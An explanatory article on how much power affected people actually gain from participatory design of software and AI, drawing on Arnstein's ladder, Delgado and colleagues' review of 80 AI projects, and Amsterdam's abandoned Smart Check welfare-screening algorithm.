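# Participation by affected people in software development: which forms leave power where it is and which shift it

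## What participation and power mean in a software project

In software development, participation is the involvement of people affected by a system in designing, building, evaluating or governing it. These affected stakeholders need not be users. A job applicant may never see the program that ranks their CV, yet the ranking can decide whether they get an interview. In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions and researchers brought workers into the design of workplace computers, starting the tradition called participatory design. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports that calls for participation now extend to artificial intelligence in hiring, healthcare, education and content moderation.

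People still do not agree on what participation means. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) finds that it is unclear what meaningful participation entails, and warns of co-optation, in which an organisation uses other people's involvement for its own ends. A company that asks twenty users to rate a screen and a community that runs its own system can both call their work participatory. Telling them apart requires knowing which decisions a project involves and who makes each one.

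### The decisions in a project

Early decisions in a software project largely determine what later ones can change. Suppose a housing association with 1,000 tenant households is considering software to predict which of them will fall behind on rent.

| Decision | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Whether software is the right response at all | Software, or two more debt advisers |
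| Purpose | What the system is for | Offering help early, or starting evictions sooner |
| Data | Which records the system uses | Payment history alone, or benefit claims as well |
| Objective | What the software learns to predict or maximise | Any late payment, or two months of arrears |
| Error threshold | How high a risk score must be before the system acts | The score at which staff contact a household |
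| Interface | What staff and tenants see | The staff screen and the wording of the letter |
| Deployment | Where, when and on whom the system runs | One estate on trial, or every tenant at once |
| Retirement | When the system stops, and on whose word | After a bad audit, or when the contract ends |

The right error threshold depends on what the flags are used for, so setting it is not a purely technical choice. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 households will fall behind. With a low threshold, the software flags 120 households, 40 of them correctly, so it misses 10 and raises 80 false alarms. With a high threshold, it flags 30, 20 of them correctly, and misses 30. If a flag brings a call from a debt adviser, the low threshold seems sensible, since a false alarm means one needless conversation for a tenant. If a flag brings a legal notice, the low threshold wrongly threatens 80 households with eviction.

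Now the association invites tenants to a workshop on the interface. They rewrite the letter in plain language, add a phone number and ask for translations, and the association agrees to everything. The letter is better, but if its purpose is early eviction, it is still an eviction letter. The workshop gave the tenants no say over that purpose, which they would have changed from eviction to help from the debt advisers.

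Projects do not always move through their stages in order, and a late review can reopen an early choice. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on AI in city planning, Mushkani (2026) proposes checkpoints from "co-framing" to "co-maintenance" and proposes that cities recommission their systems periodically.

### Participation, influence and the reasons for both

The tenants at the workshop participated but had no influence on the question that mattered most. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) discusses Scandinavian research on system development and distinguishes participation, which is users' involvement in developing a system, from influence, which is the power to make design decisions. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that if an organisation will not introduce the changes that designers and users have worked out together, the process becomes "a pleasant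 experiment for those who participated".

Influence can be informal. A designer may take a tenant's advice because it is good, and a director may take it because the local newspaper is watching. A decision right is firmer because it is a recognised entitlement to make, block or reopen a decision, whether or not the other side likes the result. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, a review of AI in newsrooms, treat decision rights as one part of editorial authority and the recognition of someone's knowledge as another. People can have their knowledge recognised without having decision rights, as when an expert panel advises and others decide.

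Bjerknes and Bratteteig list three reasons usually given for involving users. Participation improves the knowledge on which designers build a system. It gives people realistic expectations and reduces their resistance to change. It also increases workplace democracy by giving members of an organisation the right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work. They call the first two reasons "rather practical" and the third cultural and political.

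The practical reasons for participation can be met without any transfer of power. Tenants might tell the housing association that arrears rise whenever the benefit office pays late, and the developers might add payment dates to the data. The predictions would improve, but the association could still use them for evictions. Tenants who have attended meetings may also object less when the system is introduced. The organiser could count both results as successes. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) note that designers have turned to participatory methods when they expected public scepticism, and that international development agencies saw participation as a way past local resistance to their schemes. Delgado and colleagues add that a "better" outcome can mean one closer to stakeholders' values or one that brings the designers profit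 or legitimacy, and that these may conflict. The democratic reason for participation, unlike the practical ones, cannot be met if the organiser keeps every decision.

### Arnstein's ladder

Writers on AI still measure participation with a scale from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods. Her *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) defines citizen participation as citizen power and ranks eight types of it by how far citizens could determine the result.

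She called the two lowest rungs nonparticipation. In manipulation (rung 1), officials put residents on committees to engineer their support. She describes a neighbourhood council whose members signed for a $2-million-a-year service centre and learned after it opened that it only referred people to the old waiting lines across town. In therapy (rung 2), organisers treat the participants as the problem. A father complained to a local anti-poverty agency that a hospital doctor had sent his sick baby home and the baby had died that afternoon. The agency's board invited him to child-care sessions instead of investigating the hospital.

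Informing (3) sends information one way, from officials to citizens. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents pointed out that four of six planned playgrounds would go to the white part of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. An official replied with a long technical account of land and costs, and the residents endorsed the plan. Consultation (4) collects opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings. In New Haven, Connecticut, organisers asked 300 mostly hostile residents to vote by show of hands for or against each part of a proposal that was already written, such as a health clinic. Placation (5) gives a few residents seats on a board where others hold the majority, or lets residents advise endlessly while officials judge whether the advice is feasible.

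Arnstein classed informing, consultation and placation as tokenism because people on these rungs of her ladder can hear, speak and even advise, but lack the "muscle" to make officials act. She wrote that informing people could be the most important first step, but she objected when officials offered these rungs as the full extent of participation.

From partnership (6) upwards, citizens have some power over decisions. Philadelphia wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and then asked community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened to mobilise the neighbourhood against it, won time to review it, and returned with a replacement section on participation, which the city adopted word for word. Their organisation ended up with five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff and expenses, and the power to hold back plans until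 it and the city had settled their differences. Under delegated power (7), citizens have a majority or a veto. Residents of the Hill neighbourhood in New Haven formed a corporation that took eleven of 21 board seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. Under citizen control (8), residents govern and manage the programme. No Model City qualified, because city councils kept final approval. Arnstein drew her examples from elsewhere, including a farmers' cooperative in Alabama with an elected board.

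Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities came to share significant power with residents. All but one of them did so in response to angry demands from citizens rather than on their own initiative.

Arnstein admitted that her ladder simplifies. Real programmes might have 150 rungs, and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. A more important problem for software, which she did not discuss, is that a rung describes how much power people have but not which decisions it covers. The housing association's tenants could have full control over the wording of the letter and no say in the purpose.

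### Agendas and the interests of the organiser

An agenda is the set of questions on which participants may comment or decide. Whoever sets it can shape the result even while leaving the choice to others. Arnstein reports that in surveys of poor neighbourhoods, mothers repeatedly said they most wanted playgrounds for small children. Most of the women did not know what the options were and assumed that a small request stood a better chance. She thought playgrounds might have ranked lower if the women had known that a free health insurance plan was possible. Nobody overruled them, but an agency could have built every playground they asked for and still missed what they needed more.

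*Disentangling the Power Dynamics in Participatory Data Physicalisation* (2025) lists agendas and the power to delay or omit decisions among the influences on a design process. In AI projects, the omitted decision is often whether to use AI at all. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that many such projects take AI as given, so participants help improve a system without being asked to judge its promised benefits.

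Cooke and Kothari (2001), in *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, argued that participation can strengthen those who organise it. Their book is about international development, where agencies had adopted participatory methods almost everywhere. Christens and Speer (2006), in their review essay *Tyranny/Transformation*, summarise the three tyrannies that the editors identify. First, funders and agencies keep control of decisions while describing the process as participatory. Second, group meetings conceal inequalities among local people and sometimes worsen them, because a poor villager who speaks frankly in public may suffer for it afterwards. Third, enthusiasm for participation prevents discussion of other methods.

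When local people attend, the aid agency organising the process gains credibility for decisions it has already made. Their participation also makes those decisions cheaper to carry out and improves the agency's image. Detailed fieldwork is good evidence that these things happen but weak evidence of how often. Aid also differs from software in some respects. A village that needs a funder's money has more reason to go along with the process than a customer who can delete an app, though a tenant or an employee is in a position much more like the villager's.

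### Whether limited participation is better than none

Hickey and Mohan edited a second collection in 2004 in response to the first. According to Christens and Speer, its contributors do not deny the criticisms, but recommend that practitioners promise less and claim that even modest participation may be better than development without any participation.

Arnstein's own material offers them some support. Model Cities planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit, offered advice and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Consultation alone changed the programme. But the planners had misread a need and apparently had little to lose by admitting it, whereas a landlord who wants quicker evictions has much more to lose.

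Limited participation also has drawbacks. One woman told Arnstein's contemporaries that nothing ever came of their surveys, except that the interviewer earned $3 an hour and her own washing did not get done. A larger drawback is that an organiser may be able to answer every later objection by pointing out that meetings were held.

Christens and Speer, like one of the contributors to the 2004 book, call for more evidence. The most useful evidence would compare similar projects with limited participation and with none. An observer would need the organiser's plan from before the first meeting, to rule out changes the organiser would have made anyway. The observer would record what participants asked for, what changed, and whether opponents found the project harder to stop. The results would support Hickey and Mohan's contributors if consultation brought changes that people wanted and left them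 as free to object as before, and Cooke and Kothari if it brought small changes and silenced opposition to the large ones. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would supply part of this record by noting whether and how participation changed an AI system. It also recommends independent oversight, because organisations might fill in the fields for show.

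### Tokenism, pseudo-participation and participation washing

Tokenism is asking people for their views without giving them power over the outcome. Pseudo-participation is a process that looks participatory but only lets participants choose among, or comment on, options that others have set. *The Design of Pseudo-Participation* (Palacin, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds in digital public services. The first is in the finished tool, which gives the public an illusion of taking part, and the second is in the design process, which gives affected people no agency. An organiser of online town halls interviewed for *Civic Technologies* (2020) described something close to the first kind. The organisers disable the chat, and residents can take part only by identifying themselves and speaking up.

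Participation washing is presenting limited, extractive or unpaid involvement as empowerment to gain legitimacy. Sloane and colleagues warn machine-learning researchers against it and observe that people already do much of the field's work, often without consent or pay, by labelling images, solving image CAPTCHAs and compensating for system errors. Participation washing is a misleading claim about what the involvement is, whereas tokenism is a lack of power and pseudo-participation offers only a closed set of options.

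### Four questions for any case

Delgado and colleagues sort projects by four dimensions (why, what, who and how) and four modes, from consulting people to letting them own the project. Four simpler questions are enough to find out where power lies in a particular case.

1. Who decided whether to build the system? If the organiser settled this before inviting anyone, the most consequential item was never on the agenda. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) cites, as the demanding standard, lasting relationships in which communities help determine whether and how to build a model.
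2. What could participants change? The answer should name decisions, such as the data or the threshold, since "the design" can mean anything from the purpose to the colour of a button.
3. Who took part, and who chose them? Federal staff found that Model Cities committees leaned towards upwardly mobile working-class residents, whose consent was a poor guide to the views of the unemployed or the young.
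4. What happened when participants said no? In Providence the agency's plan stood, and in Philadelphia the city rewrote its application. Where nobody objected, one has to ask whether objecting was safe, a condition that *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a paper on AI rules in a design classroom, sets beside earlier involvement and shared authority.

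## Delgado et al.'s typology and what it found in 80 AI projects

Delgado and colleagues built their typology to compare AI projects that are all described as participatory but give people very different amounts of say. They took their criteria from nine older traditions outside AI that involve people in designing products, making policy or doing research.

### How the framework was made

Five of the nine traditions come from design. User-centred design, which has become the most common process in industry, involves end users when designers work out what people need and when they test their ideas. Service design and value-sensitive design also consider people whom a system affects indirectly, and value-sensitive design concentrates on what those people value. In co-design, designers and stakeholders create a product together from start to finish. Participatory design is similar but has the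 openly political aim of challenging existing power structures.

The other four come from research and political theory. In participatory action research, members of the group under study help write the research questions and interpret the results. Participatory democracy involves citizens in public decisions. Social choice theory, which Delgado et al. group with mechanism design, combines individual preferences mathematically. Deliberation theory arose in response to such methods. Its supporters want small groups to discuss the options, hear evidence and reconsider.

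These traditions would differ on how the housing association should set the error threshold for its rent-arrears software. A social choice theorist might ask all 1,000 households to rank three possible thresholds. A deliberation theorist might bring 20 tenants together for a weekend with a statistician and a debt adviser. A participatory designer would want tenants to help draw up the options, and perhaps to discuss whether the association needs a risk score at all.

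Three of the researchers compared the traditions by affinity diagramming, a common way to make sense of many notes. Each idea goes on a separate card, and related cards are grouped before the groups are named. Working on a virtual whiteboard, the three looked for how each tradition connected participation with agency, and for questions that recurred even when the answers differed. They repeated the exercise until they agreed.

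An earlier workshop paper, *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), set out five questions. Four of them became the dimensions of the final grid. The fifth, about how power is distributed among stakeholders and between them and the designers, cut across the other four. It is no longer a question in the 2023 version, where a scale of stakeholders' power forms the grid's second axis.

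### Four dimensions and four modes

The dimensions are why participation is needed, what is open to stakeholders' input, who is involved, and what form participation takes. The modes differ in how much power stakeholders have. When a project consults stakeholders, they state their preferences, for instance by ranking policies, and someone else decides what to do with the answers. When it includes them, they also discuss the options, which other people wrote. When it collaborates with them, they help create the candidate designs. When stakeholders own a project, they shape the procedure as well as the result, as in research where community members help set the questions and choose the methods.

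Four dimensions and four modes make sixteen cells. The table fills them with invented examples from the housing association.

| | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | To make the letter easier to read | To bring the software closer to tenants' values | To work out with tenants what the software is for | To pursue goals that tenants set |
| What | The letter and the staff screen | A choice between thresholds that the developers propose | Purpose, data and thresholds, which tenants and staff draft together | Everything, including whether to have the software |
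| Who | Tenants whom staff already know | Volunteers whom staff pick from every estate | People whom staff and the tenants' association choose jointly | Delegates whom tenants elect |
| What form | One survey | A discussion of fixed options | A series of workshops in which tenants draft designs | A procedure that tenants design, ending in their own vote |

A single project can fall into a different column in each row. Suppose the association wants software that fits its tenants' values. It asks tenants to elect twelve delegates, who meet the designers every month for half a year and draft new versions of the letter and the staff screen. The delegates can't change anything else. The project sits under "include" for why, "consult" for what, "own" for who and "collaborate" for form.

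The association could truthfully advertise the election and the six meetings, but whatever mandate the delegates have from other tenants, they cannot use it to stop early evictions. Scoring the modes from 1 to 4 and averaging them would give 2.5, the middle of the scale, and hide this limit on their power. Delgado and colleagues intend the grid to show how a particular combination of choices affects the agency of the people involved, not to produce a single grade.

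### What 80 projects offered

The authors then applied the grid to 80 research papers. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing papers, and leading AI conferences for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design" alongside "AI" or "machine learning". They included papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system, and excluded those that only argued for participation or criticised it. Two authors classified the papers and settled disagreements by discussion.

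| Dimension | What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Aimed to improve the user experience | 80 |
| Why | Aimed to bring the AI closer to stakeholders' preferences and values | 52 |
| Why | Involved stakeholders in order to shape scope and purpose | 8 |
| What | Let stakeholders shape the user interface | 80 |
| What | Let them affect the model, its features, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
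| What | Let them rule out AI | 0 |
| Who | Had project leads choose most of the participants | 74 |
| Who | Found participants through relationships with community groups | 6 |
| Who | Kept community stakeholders involved throughout | 3 |
| What form | Collected preferences or values, for example by survey, interview or role-play | 68 |
| What form | Met the same people more than once | 18 |
| What form | Discussed with stakeholders, early on, how they should take part | 0 |

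Every project let people shape the interface, including how the system explains its output, but only a tenth let them affect the model. If the housing association's tenants could shape only the interface, they could reword a letter but not decide which households receive one.

In 47 projects, the leads chose participants based on assumptions about their background, and recruited whoever was convenient or volunteered. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values, 57 did so only once. A team that meets people once cannot check whether it understood them, and the participants get no chance to object to what it built. Among the exceptions were Lee and colleagues, who designed social robots. They interviewed participants, brainstormed with them, and later took the final ideas back to the community.

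The count of zero for ruling out AI may partly reflect how the sample was chosen. Delgado et al. collected papers about the design of AI systems, so a project whose participants persuaded the team to hire two more debt advisers instead would probably not have been included. They acknowledge that these were "AI projects" by definition. The low figures for the model and for scope and purpose are better evidence of how little projects offered participants, because a team can open both to discussion and still build AI.

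Published papers are also a selected sample. Delgado et al. say they may have missed work outside computing conferences, such as reports from policy institutes, and projects that use other words for participation. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. Companies have little reason to publish token surveys, and leaving these out would make practice look better than it is. But the sample may also be missing communities that run their own systems and have no interest in writing for a computing conference, which would make practice look worse.

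### Whether later reviews change the picture

The counts describe practice as of 2023. Several later publications give a similar account, but some mostly repeat older findings. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes most participatory efforts as brief or confined to a single phase, citing work from 2022. Mushkani, who also relies on earlier literature, puts many AI initiatives in the tokenistic middle of Arnstein's ladder because they run surveys and one-off consultations, or publish transparency reports, without giving anyone an enforceable right to influence. This agreement shows that researchers accept the diagnosis, but it adds little evidence for it.

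Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, examined a new set of papers. They searched journals and conferences in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and design computer systems, for work published between January 2019 and July 2025. A paper had to mention participatory AI and have both "design" and "justice" in its abstract. The search returned 202 papers, and they kept 26.

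In 18 of the 26 papers, participation took place while people were still defining the problem, or the paper argued that it should. That is a much larger share than in the 2023 counts, where eight of 80 projects let stakeholders shape scope and purpose, but much of this early participation was not tied to a decision. Ten of the 26 papers produced theories or methods, and another seven explored possibilities through activities such as speculative design, in which people imagine alternative technologies. A workshop can discuss what a system should be for without binding any organisation to build it that way.

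The same review found ten papers in which researchers and participants exchanged information to guide a design, and five that attempted or recommended an equal partnership. Papers with "justice" in the abstract should be more likely than most to describe or recommend sharing power, so the small number of partnerships supports the earlier finding. Lupetti and colleagues also found that participants rarely came from community-led organisations, a point the 2023 counts cover only briefly. Such organisations can contest, refuse and negotiate in ways that are harder for individuals. One exception was a group of San Diego residents who organised to demand a role in overseeing the city's "smart" streetlights.

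*Voices in the Loop* (2026) describes a public repository of participatory AI projects that may provide a more systematic record. Its curators include projects with decision points where stakeholders' input can shape the outcome, and they record how much influence people had separately from the roles they played. That should make good cases easier to compare. The repository will not show how common empty consultation is, because the emptiest consultations do not qualify for inclusion.

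### Why teams did less than they wanted

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had written at least one of the 80 papers. Seven worked in universities, three in industry, one in the public sector and one at a non-profit. Many had hoped to give participants more power than they did, and mostly blamed constraints set by their organisations.

In companies, senior management set the targets. One interviewee felt a need to "fight more with management" to get stakeholders' interests onto the list of priorities, and another had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course. Even a company interested in participation could insist that the team involve other people for business reasons, or bring in the project's sponsors. University researchers had to publish quickly, meet tenure requirements and fit projects into a semester. One had planned a project lasting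 several years, hoping to find funding for it. When funding runs out, the work can stop even though participants have given their time to it.

In the public sector, the law could determine both what was open to decision and who took part. The 2021 workshop paper reports that legislation had required some agencies to use AI risk-assessment tools, which left open only how to deploy them. An interviewee who worked on social welfare pointed out that the children affected had no say because they could not legally make decisions.

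Participants' time also limits how much they can take part. One interviewee said that full participation would mean a person coming to the office and making every decision with the team, until they no longer "have a life to live". Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man that helps to justify diluted involvement. Their criticism is fair, because people can have more power without spending more time. Exercising a veto over a system's purpose might take a tenant two evenings, while half a year of workshops on a letter would give them less power.

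*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in commercial AI labs. Practitioners found participation expensive, scattered across the company and hard to plan without a clear context of use. They worried about exploiting people, and nobody had an incentive to be open about using participatory methods. As a result, participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

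For their 2023 study, Delgado and colleagues interviewed only people who ran projects, not participants, and they name this as the most important gap for future work to fill. Organisers can explain which obstacles they met, but they can't reliably say whether participants felt heard or would have given more time in exchange for more power. One interviewee did admit to starting with "the people we could easily contact" and leaving out the groups the project was meant to benefit.

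### Three kinds of proxy

Many teams had little time and limited access to affected stakeholders, so they used proxies, which are people or models that stand in for those stakeholders. Delgado et al. found three kinds.

Some teams used human stand-ins for affected people. Policymakers summarised what affected users were saying, teachers role-played as children to help design a robot, and actors played patients so that a team could explore what caregivers might need from a health-counselling bot. One interviewee recruited colleagues who shared a background with the target group, but conceded that employees of a technology company were "strange in different ways". Delgado and colleagues call the risk here mistaken identity, since teachers who know children well are still not children, and members of the same demographic group may want different things. Teams also tend to pick stand-ins who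 are easy to reach, so the most marginalised people are the most likely to go unrepresented.

In other projects, specialists in user experience (UX) or HCI mediated between stakeholders and the engineers who built the model. They decided whom to invite and how participants would interact with the team. Interviewees valued them because they could explain the technology to people unfamiliar with it, and some papers credited them with tempering engineers' optimism. But they also kept the two sides apart. A member of one team said that the HCI people talked to participants a lot, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". This creates a risk of biased intermediation, in which the mediator amplifies some voices and leaves out others, perhaps unintentionally. An engineer who sets a threshold may then know its effects only from the mediator's summary.

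The third kind of proxy is a trained preference model. Stakeholders make a series of choices, a machine-learning model is trained on them, and the model is then used to vote on later decisions in their place. One interviewee's project used this approach because it relied on volunteers who had only about a minute for each resource allocation, and nobody could vote a hundred times a day. The model can become outdated as people's views change. In that project, views changed during the training itself, and the interviewee likened the task to "trying to hit a moving target". A participant might begin by wanting resources close to home, then start to care about poverty and income elsewhere after comparing several pairs of options.

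A preference model would have another weakness even if nobody's views ever changed. It can only choose among the options its developers give it, while a teacher standing in for children can object that the robot is a bad idea. The authors also mention researchers who generate synthetic user data with language models. This is even further from participation, since a team could produce the data without meeting a single affected person.

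*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes that organisations record when experts or intermediaries act on behalf of a community, so that nobody confuses this with direct involvement. Keeping this record would take little effort and would correct a misleading label, but it would not make the proxies any more accurate.

### Two cautions about the grid

Delgado and colleagues present the grid as a description of what projects do, not as a claim that every project should aim for the "own" column, although some of the literature behind it treats full ownership as the goal. They advise teams to specify how much agency and decision-making authority stakeholders will have, and to set a realistic goal for each dimension.

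There are good reasons not to make ownership the universal goal. If the housing association's tenants owned the software that allocated its empty flats, they would be deciding about people on the waiting list, who are also affected but would have no vote. Birhane and colleagues make the related argument that participatory activities convened by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics, especially in matters involving coercive law enforcement.

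An organiser could misuse this caution to keep control of every decision. Committing in advance to a mode for each dimension makes that harder, because outsiders can then ask why tenants are allowed to discuss the letter but not the purpose.

Delgado et al. also caution that some participation may be worse than none. They have in mind participation that takes from people and harms them, token involvement that strengthens whoever was already powerful, and pseudo-participation that takes the place of something better. Three of their interviewees disagreed, arguing that any participation, however limited, was better than nothing. One of them admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours.

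As in the dispute over development projects, much depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the tenants were about to win a public hearing and the association offered a two-hour workshop instead, the workshop left them worse off. The 80 papers cannot settle the matter because they describe what teams did but not what the participation replaced.

### Three other ways to classify participation

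Sloane and colleagues divide participation in machine learning into work, consultation and justice. Participation as work includes all the labour these systems depend on, whether or not anyone calls it participation. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that researchers used to train image-recognition systems. Hundreds of thousands of people took the pictures, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled them. This labour could not appear in the 80-paper study, because its search terms found only projects that described themselves as participatory.

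Because Sloane and colleagues treat this activity as work, they can ask for consent, a way to opt out, and pay, as workers usually do. They also draw attention to scale. A company may consult people in one city while developing a product, then sell it in fifty others without consulting anyone there. The grid doesn't cover this because it describes a single design process. But Sloane and colleagues' category of consultation doesn't distinguish a meeting about fonts from one about error thresholds. Their category of justice calls for long-term partnerships built on trust and mutual benefit. This standard is demanding but hard to check, and they doubt that commercial products can meet it at all.

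Birhane and colleagues classify participation by its goal. Some projects aim to improve an algorithm's performance, for example by having people label or document data. Others aim to improve the design process through focus groups, user studies or co-design. In a third group, which Birhane and colleagues call collective exploration, the agenda follows from a community's own needs, and the community can discard the proposed tool. They say this is rare in AI, partly because it is slow and the field values efficiency and novelty.

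Birhane and colleagues' most useful addition is to ask who benefits after a project ends. They describe Masakhane, an online community that works on machine translation for African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined, with no entry requirements or fixed roles, and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 translation benchmarks, from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. The project would do well on all four dimensions of the grid. Yet Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could take the results, profit from them and give the speakers little in return. The weakness of their scheme is that a project's goal doesn't determine who holds power. An organiser can sincerely want to explore a problem with a community and still make the final decision alone.

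In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) used Arnstein's ladder to analyse recent papers on participatory approaches to AI. They found that most of the work informed or consulted people rather than making them partners or delegating control to them. This agrees with the 80-paper study, although the two teams used different scales. Both relied on published research, so they may share its gaps.

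Corbett and colleagues also found that papers are often written in a way that makes it hard to tell how much power participants had. If a team reports that "feedback was incorporated", a reader cannot tell who made the changes or which requests they rejected. The 2023 counts have the same problem, because Delgado and colleagues had to classify projects largely from descriptions by the people who ran them. The grid is still better than a single rung at describing cases like the elected delegates who could only edit a letter.

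The grid has no row for what happened when participants objected. A team could collaborate with stakeholders on every dimension and still overrule them on the point they cared about most. Birhane and colleagues come closest to covering this, with a list of questions for organisers that includes how the process will allow for disagreement and whether people can withdraw without harm. These questions cover what organisers plan to do, but whether they will accept a refusal becomes clear only when somebody refuses.

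## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and the council that advised against it

In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates advised the city of Amsterdam to stop work on Smart Check, an algorithm for screening benefit applications. The city removed some variables from the algorithm and carried on. In November 2023 it ended the project because it could not rule out discrimination, which the council had warned about.

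There are two main accounts of how much the advice mattered. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, gives the city's version. The other comes from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the algorithm and its results through a public records request. Their joint article is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and Lighthouse Reports gives the statistics in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

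### What Smart Check was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators if it looks suspicious. Investigators can demand bank records and summon applicants to city hall, and they sometimes visit homes unannounced. An investigation may also delay payments. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

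The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified, and expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to protect people from debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Applicants flagged by the model would still be referred to an investigator.

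Dutch authorities had a poor record with such systems. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

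For Smart Check, the team chose an explainable boosting machine. This type of model adds up separate contributions from an applicant's characteristics, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The final version used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. Any application scoring above 0.56 went for further investigation.

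The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. These covered only people whom city staff had already chosen to investigate, so the model could learn the staff's biases. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### A council with a right to advise

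The municipality had set up the Participation Council through an ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015). It had up to 15 members. At least five seats were for welfare clients in their own right, and the rest were for organisations that represented them, each with at most one seat. The city's executive (the mayor and aldermen) wrote the profile for members and appointed people the Participation Council nominated.

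The council's members could advise on any policy affecting welfare clients, whether or not the city had asked, and the executive had to explicitly consider their advice. They had no veto and could not delay a decision for long, because they had four weeks to answer a request, extendable once by up to four more, and the executive did not consider late advice. But they had a budget, a secretary and a guarantee that the welfare department would not penalise clients for serving. People at a one-off design workshop rarely have such protection when they object.

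City staff presented Smart Check to the members in late 2021, about two years after design work began. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the staff explained its purpose, data, variables and bias analysis, and then took questions. Two more meetings followed. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the late 1970s.

In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". Its members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud. They also thought the use of personal data was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. More broadly, they objected that the city used algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

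The city would use the model to assess applicants partly by what investigators had found in the files of other people with similar assets or addresses. This weakens a reply the city could have made to the complaint about proportion, that the model would add little intrusion because caseworkers already read every application.

| What the Participation Council objected to | What the city did |
|---|---|
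| Age and other variables as risk factors | Removed age and other variables that might introduce bias |
| Disproportionate use of personal data | Used fewer variables and took more care to show responsible use, but still planned to score every application |
| No transparency or democratic control | Listed Smart Check in a public register in spring 2023 and informed the elected city council that March |
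| The experiment as a whole | Continued it |

The members could therefore change what went into the model but not whether the city used it. On Arnstein's ladder this is still tokenism, because officials still decided whether to accept the advice. After about six months, the Participation Council stopped taking part. By leaving, its members lost any say in how the team later corrected the model's bias, but staying would have meant helping to refine a system they thought should not exist.

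### From the first test to the pilot

The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, whose members included people on welfare, advised against it.

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model did not use nationality or gender, so it must have picked up differences between these groups from other characteristics. Removing variables, the main concession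 to the Participation Council, could not by itself prevent the discrimination the council's members feared.

Whether a model is biased also depends on the measure. City staff chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, wrongly flagging 17.7% of them and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. The result was reversed when counting only the applicants it flagged, of whom 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly. The city's choice of measure was defensible, but it was also a decision about who should bear the harm, and the people at risk could have helped to make it.

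The team reweighted the training data to correct the bias. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the algorithm was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

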